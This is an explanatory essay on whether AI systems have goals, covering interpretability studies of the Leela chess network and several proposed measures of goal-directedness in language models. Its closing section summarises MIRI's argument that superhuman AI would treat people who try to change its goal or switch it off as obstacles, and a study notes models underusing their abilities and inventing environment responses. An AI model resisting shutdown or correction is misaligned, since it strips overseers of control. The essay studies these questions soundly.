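Xiong learned Leela's habits at queen odds by playing against it. People often describe such habits as if the program had opinions. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) quotes Dennett's account of a chess program designer who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that none of the rival program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

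The mobility term in Shannon's evaluation formula, worth 0.1 for each extra legal move, shows how a program could have this habit. Suppose both players have begun by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares, and White is choosing between a queen move and a knight move. (The count for White assumes that it is White's turn again.)

| White's move | White's legal moves | Black's legal moves | Score for mobility |
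| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen to h5 | 39 | 26 | +1.3 |
| Knight to f3 | 27 | 29 | −0.2 |

A program that looks one move ahead would rate the queen move 1.5 pawns higher, although Black could then gain time by attacking the queen. The formula favours the move because it rewards having many moves, and a queen in the open usually has more than any other piece. It has no term for bringing out the queen.

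Some philosophers take talk of beliefs and desires more literally. According to the language of thought hypothesis, someone who wants something has a sentence-like representation of it stored in their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes the usual metaphor of beliefs as sentences in a "belief-box" and desires as sentences in a "desire-box". The boxes stand for the different ways the mind uses the two kinds of sentence. Dennett's example shows that attributing a desire to a system can be useful even if the system stores no matching sentence. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the program had only a tendency, not a real desire.

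Leela's search code resembles a desire-box for winning. When the search reaches a checkmate, a stalemate or a draw by rule, ordinary code gives the position its exact value, and the search favours moves that lead to high values. The neural network contains no such code. Its weights come from training, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what the weights represent.

### Evidence that the network looks ahead

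In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues gave the first evidence that Leela's network looks ahead to future moves. They studied its policy output alone, with the search switched off. A bot that plays this way, using a slightly smaller network, has reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. A network could play this well by looking ahead or by learning many rules of thumb.

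The network keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and 15 layers update these lists one after another. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which copy information between squares. A head has a weight for every pair of squares, which controls how much information passes from one to the other.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move. They removed the ones that a much smaller network solved easily and the ones that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook from d4 to h4 with checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook move before White moves the knight.

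The researchers first tested this with *activation patching*. They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked, and chose alterations that hardly affected the smaller network. Then they ran Leela's network on the original puzzle, but overwrote the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered puzzle. If this lowers the probability of the correct move, the network was using information stored on that square.

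The square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Overwriting it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1−p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, which would reduce 50% only to 37%.

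Their second method was *ablation*, disabling a part and seeing what changes. One head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's destination square to the first move's destination square. Setting the one attention weight used for this copying to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

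Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land, so the network couldn't use them to work out what the rook would do there. In puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

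The third method, *probing*, involves training a small separate model to read information from the network's numbers. The probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. Probing alone would show only that the information is present, but the other two methods show that the network uses it.

These findings apply to difficult tactical puzzles. In 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the solution begins with a sacrifice. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other weights. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several.

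A follow-up by Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves further ahead. The probe could still predict the seventh move (the player's fourth) better than a probe on a random network, but its accuracy was low. Cruz thinks this is near the limit of how far the network looks ahead. The network also relies on different heads in different kinds of position. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more.

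Cruz also used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that one line depended on often made the network choose the other line, as we would expect if the network considers both. This is weak evidence on its own, because making one move less probable raises the probability of the others in any network.

These studies looked for representations of future moves, not of winning, so they tell us more about how the network plans than about the goal. In sharp positions the network seems to do something closer to search than to looking up a stored move, but it may still rely on an old definition of winning, as a table of stored moves would.

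### Solutions that the network drops

A network can compute a good move and then not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, studies the same network with the *logit lens*. This method cancels the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passes what remains to the policy output, which gives the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

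In the researchers' tournament, the network played at about 600 Elo when stopped after its first layer, 1670 when stopped after its second-last layer, and 2268 with all its layers. The top-ranked move can also change from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the winning knight sacrifice ranks first at layer 6, falls behind a losing queen check at layer 9 and a rook move at layer 12, and finishes with a probability of 87.5%.

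In other puzzles, the correct move leads at some layer but loses its lead by the end. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 that it forgot. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct earlier moves had been played, to ensure that it could finish the combination if someone else started it.

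The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in nearly half. The network wrongly chooses a quiet move in 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles.

When the researchers repeated the three tests on these positions, the results were similar to those for solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. This suggests that look-ahead does not simply fail in these positions. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

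Showing that look-ahead produced the solution in the intermediate layers is harder. The researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which they had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-last layer. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. They consider the 29.9% a lower bound, because the information can travel by other routes. Even so, rules of thumb could have been enough in many of the remaining cases.

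### Turning down the preference for safe play

The researchers suspected that late layers override the solution because they favour safe moves. To test this, they used the hand-written evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated the average change in each term across all legal moves, weighted by the probability the layer gave each move.

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 40 centipawns and a quiet move raises it by 20. If a layer assigns the sacrifice a probability of 70% and the quiet move 30%, the average change in king safety, weighted by probability, is −22 centipawns. If another layer assigns them 20% and 80%, the average is +8, so that layer favours king safety more. In 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games, earlier layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured king safety.

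A trend of this kind doesn't show that safety causes the forgetting, so the researchers intervened. Using ordinary games, they calculated which direction in the network's internal numbers would make it give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the second-last layer the opposite way, with a strength chosen on a separate set of puzzles. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, while random pushes helped far less.

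With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to recover, so the change must do more than remove an override. It makes the network more aggressive, and aggressive moves tend to solve puzzles. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the forgetting, but it doesn't establish that 71.7% of the solutions were already complete. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but tested the cause in only one.

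The network's preference for safe play is represented more explicitly than the tendency to bring the queen out early, but less explicitly than a desire stored as a sentence. Nobody has found a statement in the network that safe moves are good. But the researchers could weaken the preference using a direction they found in the network's numbers, so it is more than an observer's summary of the moves.

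### A forecast that disagrees with the chosen move

Leela's value output, which forecasts the result, shares nearly all its layers with the policy output. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output gave the correct move a higher chance of winning than the move the policy output chose. Jenner and colleagues note that Leela's network generally plays better by evaluating every legal move and picking the one with the best forecast than by following the policy output.

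The two outputs don't contradict each other about the same position, though. In the puzzle position itself, the value output also misses the win:

| Position | Average forecast of a win |
| --- | --- |
| Forgotten puzzle, before any move | 21.6% |
| Forgotten puzzle, after the correct move | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzle, before any move | 63.0% |
| Solved puzzle, after the correct move | 88.6% |

The low forecast of 21.6% is close to 23.0%, the average of the forecasts after each legal move, weighted by how likely the policy is to play that move. The correct move contributes 12.8 points of this average, because it leads to a forecast of about 76% but has a probability of only about 17%. The value output forecasts roughly what would happen if the policy chose the next move, so it gives a winning position a low forecast when the policy is likely to miss the win.

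Leela's two outputs learned in training to forecast results and to imitate the search, and neither task is the same as winning. "It wants to win" describes what Leela does when the search combines the policy's suggestions, the forecasts and the exact scores for finished games. If we apply that description to the policy output alone, we will wrongly expect it to play sacrifices that it usually rejects.

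Leela's training target would have favoured the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers ran the search from Leela's training procedure on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average and made it the first choice in 99.4% of puzzles. The policy would therefore have learned to play the solutions if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, so the policy applied a preference for safe moves that is sensible in ordinary positions to positions where it is wrong.

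### What the full engine plays

The main findings of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* are about the policy output without external search. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran the whole engine on the forgotten puzzles. They also tried a version that took its policy from the second-to-last layer, before most of the overriding happens.

| Positions searched | Solved by the ordinary engine | Solved using the second-last layer's policy |
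| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first row is zero by definition, because an engine that searches only one position plays the policy's first choice. With more positions, the search quickly corrects the mistake, because the value output gives a high score to the position after the correct move. The full engine therefore usually still finds a forgotten solution, but takes longer to do so.

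The last layer also corrects some mistakes. On the 23,601 puzzles that the ordinary network solved, the second-last layer chose the correct first move only 76.7% of the time without search. Removing the last layer would therefore help with sacrifices but make the bare network much weaker overall, as the gap between 1670 and 2268 Elo also suggests.

The best way to predict the full engine's choice in these puzzles is to assume that it is trying to win. Assuming that it prefers safe moves is often a better guide to the mistakes in the policy output alone.

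The policy output would also make the goal harder to change. If a programmer reversed Leela's scores so that it tried to lose, the policy output would still favour winning moves, and the engine would need extra search to find losing ones until someone retrained the policy.

### Soares on minds without a separate goal

Nate Soares, who researches the risks of advanced AI, expects the first minds that people build to have no clearly separated goal. He expects a tangle of connected parts, with behaviour that depends on how the system resolves the tensions between them over time. He was replying to readers who thought he was claiming that an AI would have a single "goal slot" and that the difficulty would be putting the right goal into it. He thinks building a mind with anything close to a stable goal slot would itself be difficult.

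Soares also thinks that if such a system can reliably force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, it will usually be reasonable to say that it is pursuing an objective, however messy it is inside. He expects a fully developed superintelligence to have resolved most of its internal conflicts and to act as if it had one particular goal. One reader doubted this because humans, the only general intelligence we know, seem to stay uncertain about their goals. Soares stated these views to clarify what he believes and did not argue for them.

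The chess findings fit the first part of his view. Leela's developers trained its network for one game with three possible payoffs, and the network still acquired a preference for safe play that sometimes works against winning. The full engine's behaviour nevertheless fits the goal of winning very well, so a one-goal description can work even when parts of the system conflict with that goal. Language models may have similar conflicts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites studies in which correct answers appear in a model's intermediate layers, but later layers replace them with false answers encouraged by examples in the prompt or by the user's opinion.

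Leela only partly fits what Soares has in mind, because programmers wrote its payoff into the search code, separately from the network. That makes the whole engine more orderly than the minds he expects. Leela also provides hardly any evidence about whether an advanced AI would settle on one goal, because its network doesn't examine its preferences or decide which to keep. When the network favours a safe move and the search finds a winning sacrifice, the outcome depends on a rule that people wrote for combining the two.

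## Measuring how well a goal fits a system's behaviour

The goal of winning fits Leela's full engine very well and its policy output less well. Researchers have tried to quantify this kind of fit. Most of their measures are based on Dennett's view that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour, so they calculate how much assuming the goal improves an observer's predictions.

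### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A *device* description lists which output follows each input. An *agent* description gives a utility function and predicts that the system will usually choose actions that maximise it. The observer calculates how probable the behaviour is under each kind, averaging over all the devices and all the agents she is willing to consider. If she starts out thinking that the two kinds are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

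P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent description had one balloon as its goal and allowed for some mistakes. Each device description gave a move for every combination of the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front of it. The numbers below are −ln P, so a lower number means a better prediction.

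| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | More probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

In the second row the difference is 6.85 before rounding, so the behaviour is about 940 (e^6.85) times as probable under the agent descriptions. The third row shows that a system can take a poor route and still count as an agent. The last verdict is weak (a probability of 0.92) because neither kind of description predicts random moves well.

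The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the observer considered only agents that kept a single goal, the agent score was 92.1 and the device score 64.5, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and his co-authors added agents that occasionally change goals, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the triangle looked like an agent.

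Orseau and colleagues use the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. But if a device can be any computer program, the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most a fixed amount, however many games the observer watches. This is because a device description can consist of the goal plus a program that works out the moves from it. Armstrong and Mindermann make the related point that we can move a goal from the reward into the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening the effect by also penalising descriptions for the computing time they need. They call the resulting probability subjective, since it depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing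 power.

### A score in bits

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures how strongly a system's behaviour supports one stated goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues calculate it in three steps in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024).

The observer first chooses a candidate utility function over some set of outcomes, such as the payoff in chess.

She then constructs a family of noisy optimisers for that function. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, she takes the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does. For a single choice, these policies all have the form

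probability of an option ∝ e^(β × utility of the option)

Here β measures how reliably the optimiser picks better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it nearly always picks the best option. If β is negative, it prefers worse options. The simplified rule given earlier for predicting chess mistakes has the same form, with β equal to 1/s.

Finally, she finds the β that best predicts what the system does, and compares its predictions with random guesses:

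MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log₂ P_β(chosen option) − log₂(1/n) ) ]

The sum covers all the decisions, n is the number of options at each, and E is the average over the situations and choices that the system's own policy produces. MacDermott and his co-authors use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is 0.69, because e^0.69 is 2, e^−0.69 is 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. When the mouse goes towards the cheese, this 80% prediction beats a coin toss by log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. When it goes the other way, the prediction does worse than a coin toss by 1.32 bits. The average gain over a coin toss is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits.

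| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | MEG in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.28 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | 1 |

The score can't be negative, because the observer can always choose β = 0 and do as well as random guessing. It can't exceed log₂ n per decision, and it reaches that limit if the system always takes the single best option. For 40 chess moves with 30 options each, the limit is 196 bits. If two moves tied for best every time and a program always played one of them, it would score 156 bits, the same saving we found earlier by counting the bits needed to record the game.

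In the bottom rows of the table, a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score for pursuing it, which may look wrong. MacDermott and his co-authors regard the score as a measure of how unlikely the mouse's success or failure is to be an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. Without that change, MEG doesn't distinguish "trying to win" from "trying to lose".

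MEG doesn't penalise long utility functions, so it restricts what the utility can depend on to exclude the function that rewards a program for whatever it does. If the utility may depend on the program's own moves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, even that of the program that plays the alphabetically first move. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the utility may depend only on the result of the game, the alphabetical program should score close to zero, because its moves have little to do with the result.

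Two other properties follow from the definition. Doubling all the utilities leaves the score the same, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect.

### When the goal is unknown

An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can search a class of utility functions and report the highest score found. MacDermott et al. represent the utility function by a small neural network and adjust its weights together with β. The search may miss the best function, so the result is a lower bound on the highest score in the class.

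They tested both versions in a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to travel from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. 30% of the time, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

In one experiment, an optimal policy was made to act at random on a growing share of its moves, from 10% to 90%. Its score fell towards zero, both for the true reward and for the best function that the search could find. In the other experiment, the policies were always optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four along each of two edges. The score for the true reward fell because more policies do well when the target is large, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the optimal policy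 headed for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did.

Chess has the same problem. With a king and rook against a lone king, nearly every move keeps the win, so a perfect player would score close to zero for the goal of winning. The goal of "winning quickly" might score much higher, even for a player that was indifferent to speed. A low score can therefore mean that the situation gave the system little chance to show its goal. MacDermott and his co-authors say that we should treat MEG as a measure of evidence, and that a lack of evidence doesn't show that a system has no goal.

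One of their theorems is that if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate state, some utility function over that state always gives the system at least as high a score as any utility function over the outcome. In chess, an engine's next ten moves affect the result only through the position they lead to (provided that the position includes everything that matters for the rest of the game). So for those ten moves, some way of evaluating positions will always look at least as much like the engine's goal as winning does. The scores therefore can't show that the engine cares about winning and values good positions only as a means to it.

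Nobody could calculate MEG exactly for chess, because the noisy optimisers depend on how every move affects the chance of winning, and finding that out means working through the whole game. The score also covers only the situations that the system gets into, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a different first move leads them into different situations.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a measure that is easier to compute. They imagine either picking a policy at random or picking a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it than the first. They also consider *sparse* reward functions, because a policy has to plan ahead to do well on them. These functions are close to zero almost everywhere,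 as the payoff in chess is.

They trained a classifier to guess how a policy had been produced, instead of calculating the ratio. In 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies the classifier rated as more goal-directed did this less often and tended to keep more states within reach.

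They then tried the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies of it on maths problems, using a training signal from one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, from ten, or from all of them. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell the sparse training from the dense training, and ranked the three kinds of model correctly on a second set of maths problems. Calling this difference goal-directedness assumes that a sparser signal makes a language model more goal-directed, which the experiment didn't test.

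### Lack of skill or lack of a goal

A beginner may want very much to win at chess and still play moves that are hardly better than random. MEG would give her a low score, because only a noisy optimiser with a small β could predict her moves, and such an optimiser's predictions are close to random guesses. A strong player who plays carelessly out of boredom might get the same score.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these cases by comparing a system with what it could have done. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

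goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

The achievable result is the best a system with these capabilities could get. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor.

They asked language models to stack simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so it should measure each block several times and average the results. The researchers also tested separately how well the model can estimate heights. They then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated heights equally well during the tower task.

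Suppose two blocks chosen at random from a set of five make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of about 17.5 cm. If a model measures blocks well enough to build towers of 17 cm but its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures only well enough to build towers of 16.5 cm, and does build them, scores 1.

The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers while the program sometimes changed the model's action or inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia, and to combine all the tasks with unknown heights. Everitt and his co-authors tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so the results describe models that the companies have since replaced. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses.

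Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on the tasks that involved measuring could have been due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when the estimate was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any.

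The scores differed from plain performance. No model was perfect at planning and building two towers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o scored lower because it could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, yet did no better than the other models on the full task. The ranking of the models was roughly the same across tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't close most of the gap.

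These results support the idea that a model can have an ability and fail to use it. It is less certain that the failure is due to motivation. The method assumes that the models understand how the small jobs combine into the large one, and that a small job requires less goal-directedness than a large one. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. They also ruled out longer conversations as the cause. But a model may have learned in training to finish quickly. It would then be pursuing a second goal, and the score measures only its pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

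The observer also has to decide what counts as an ability. Stockfish's setting for beginners makes it play weaker moves. With the setting on, the engine scores well below 1 if we count the full search among its abilities, but it scores 1 if we treat the setting as a limit on those abilities.

### Comparing actions with decoded beliefs

A system can also fail because it is wrong about its situation. We can check a chess engine for this by printing its internal board. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the equivalent with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose weights are public.

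The model received a complete text map of a maze and had to walk to a goal square, one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open to full of walls. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to an accidental feature of the layout.

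The model was less reliable when a maze contained something that looked like a goal. If a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

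They then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations before it began to reason. The best type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was worse at locating walls. The researchers treated this approximate map as the model's beliefs and checked whether its steps made sense given those beliefs.

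On average, 57.9% of the steps that were suboptimal in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But across the five maze sizes, 82.5% of all the model's steps were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% in the real maze. So the decoded beliefs account for some mistakes but make the overall predictions slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to picking only the most likely square for the model and for the goal. Allowing up to ten candidate positions raised the decoded-map figure above the real-maze figure, but more candidates also make it easier for any step to count as optimal.

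The activations also contained some information about the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted its next step with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 41.5% before and 25% for a random guess. The best probe for longer plans used activations from before the reasoning and predicted all of the next five steps correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to make the next step easier to decode from the activations, but the map and longer plans harder to decode.

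The evidence that the model uses these representations is weaker than the evidence for Leela's look-ahead. When the researchers altered activations in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had worked, the model's actions didn't change. The actions changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at the text of the map or just before the answer.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

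If an AI system does something that nobody wanted, it may be pursuing a wrong goal or it may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure which is more common by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

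If a question has two possible answers, with the right one scored as 1 and the wrong one as 0, a model that answers wrongly 40% of the time has an average answer of 0.6. Its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which add up to an average error of 0.40. Its error-incoherence is 0.24/0.40, or 0.6. Another model might always be right on six questions out of ten and always wrong on the other four. Its average error is also 0.40, but all of it is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.

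The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or programming task, which suggests that it did not arise only because harder questions take longer. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

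Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions but higher on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to sometimes resemble industrial accidents and less often to be the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They conclude that research on badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

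Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can make fewer errors and have a higher error-incoherence, so a higher value doesn't mean that the model has become more erratic. If the first model above improves until it is wrong only 20% of the time, its variance falls from 0.24 to 0.16, but its squared bias falls faster, from 0.16 to 0.04, so its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.8. This matters for the comparison between model sizes, but it can't explain the result for longer and shorter attempts, where accuracy was similar.

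Chess engines also show that consistent errors needn't come from a wrong goal. Berliner's program, which gave up a pawn because it searched only three half-moves ahead, would make the same mistake every time it faced that position. All its error would be bias, but it wasn't trying to lose pawns. Likewise, a language model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question has probably learned something false. High bias is therefore only weak evidence that a system is steadily pursuing a wrong outcome, although high variance is good evidence that it isn't.

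### Whether an objective measure is possible

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model would give a different score.

In one example, a mouse is looking for cheese but there isn't any. Every path is then equally good, so an observer can't distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering. Both score zero on MEG, because neither can affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. An engine in a lost position against a perfect opponent would score zero for the same reason. I take this as a reason to test the mouse where there is cheese, and the engine where its moves can change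 the result. The example shows that a score is informative only in a suitable setting, which is a weaker conclusion than theirs.

Their objection about levels of detail is more serious. If the mouse reliably goes to the cheese, it may want this piece or any piece, it may want to eat it now or keep it for later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to a goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit the goal equally well with or without it. Rajcic and Søgaard's example is winning a tennis match versus winning it by a certain margin. The cliff experiment had this problem too, since a goal narrower than the true one scored higher.

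They also object that MEG models one agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it strategically. If two mice want the same cheese, what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. In chess, an observer can avoid this problem by treating a particular opponent as part of the environment, but the score then applies only to games against that opponent.

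Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to detect it. This is a problem for attempts to find a goal in a network's weights, but the probes on Leela and GPT-OSS-20B did find relevant information by reading activations while the network worked on a known task.

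One can accept much of this and still use the measures because, as Dennett held, how well an attribution predicts behaviour is a matter of fact. Once an observer has written down the candidate goal, the outcomes it may depend on, the family of noisy optimisers and the test positions, anyone who does the calculation should get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to settings where those assumptions are reasonable.

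Stating the candidates in advance also helps an observer choose between more and less specific versions of a goal. "Win" and "give checkmate" should score nearly equally on AlphaZero's ordinary games. She could then score both, unchanged, on its games under the rule that made stalemate a win, where "win" fits better. If two versions never lead to different predictions in any position she cares about, she doesn't need to choose between them.

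## Whether a chess engine's goal extends beyond the board

Two versions of a chess engine's goal can imply the same move in every position but different responses to someone trying to switch the engine off. Someone who only wants to predict chess games can ignore this difference, but it matters to people who use chess engines as evidence of how more capable AI systems will behave.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, uses Stockfish in this way. The argument in MIRI's *The Problem* has four steps:

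1. Stockfish pursues winning persistently and changes its plans to get around any obstacle.
2. To complete long, complicated tasks in a world full of surprises, an AI needs the same persistence and flexibility.
3. Companies want AI that can do such tasks, so AI that surpasses humans will very probably have both.
4. Such an AI will treat people as obstacles if they get in its way, try to change its goal or try to switch it off.

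MIRI argues separately that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goal, so the goal it defends will probably be one that nobody wanted. MIRI uses "goal-oriented behavior" to mean only that an AI persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, so the argument doesn't require the AI to have feelings.

### Persistence during a game

MIRI is right that nothing opponents do will make Stockfish go easy on them, and that if they block one plan, it looks for another. But MIRI is too generous in crediting the engine with "brilliant feints", since Stockfish doesn't set traps.

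Stockfish does nothing to prevent its operator from interrupting it or changing which side it plays for. The operator can stop the search at any moment, and the engine returns the best move it has found so far. People who use an engine to analyse a finished game ask it for White's best move, then for Black's. The engine immediately switches from looking for a win for White to looking for a win for Black, because the side to move is part of the position it receives.

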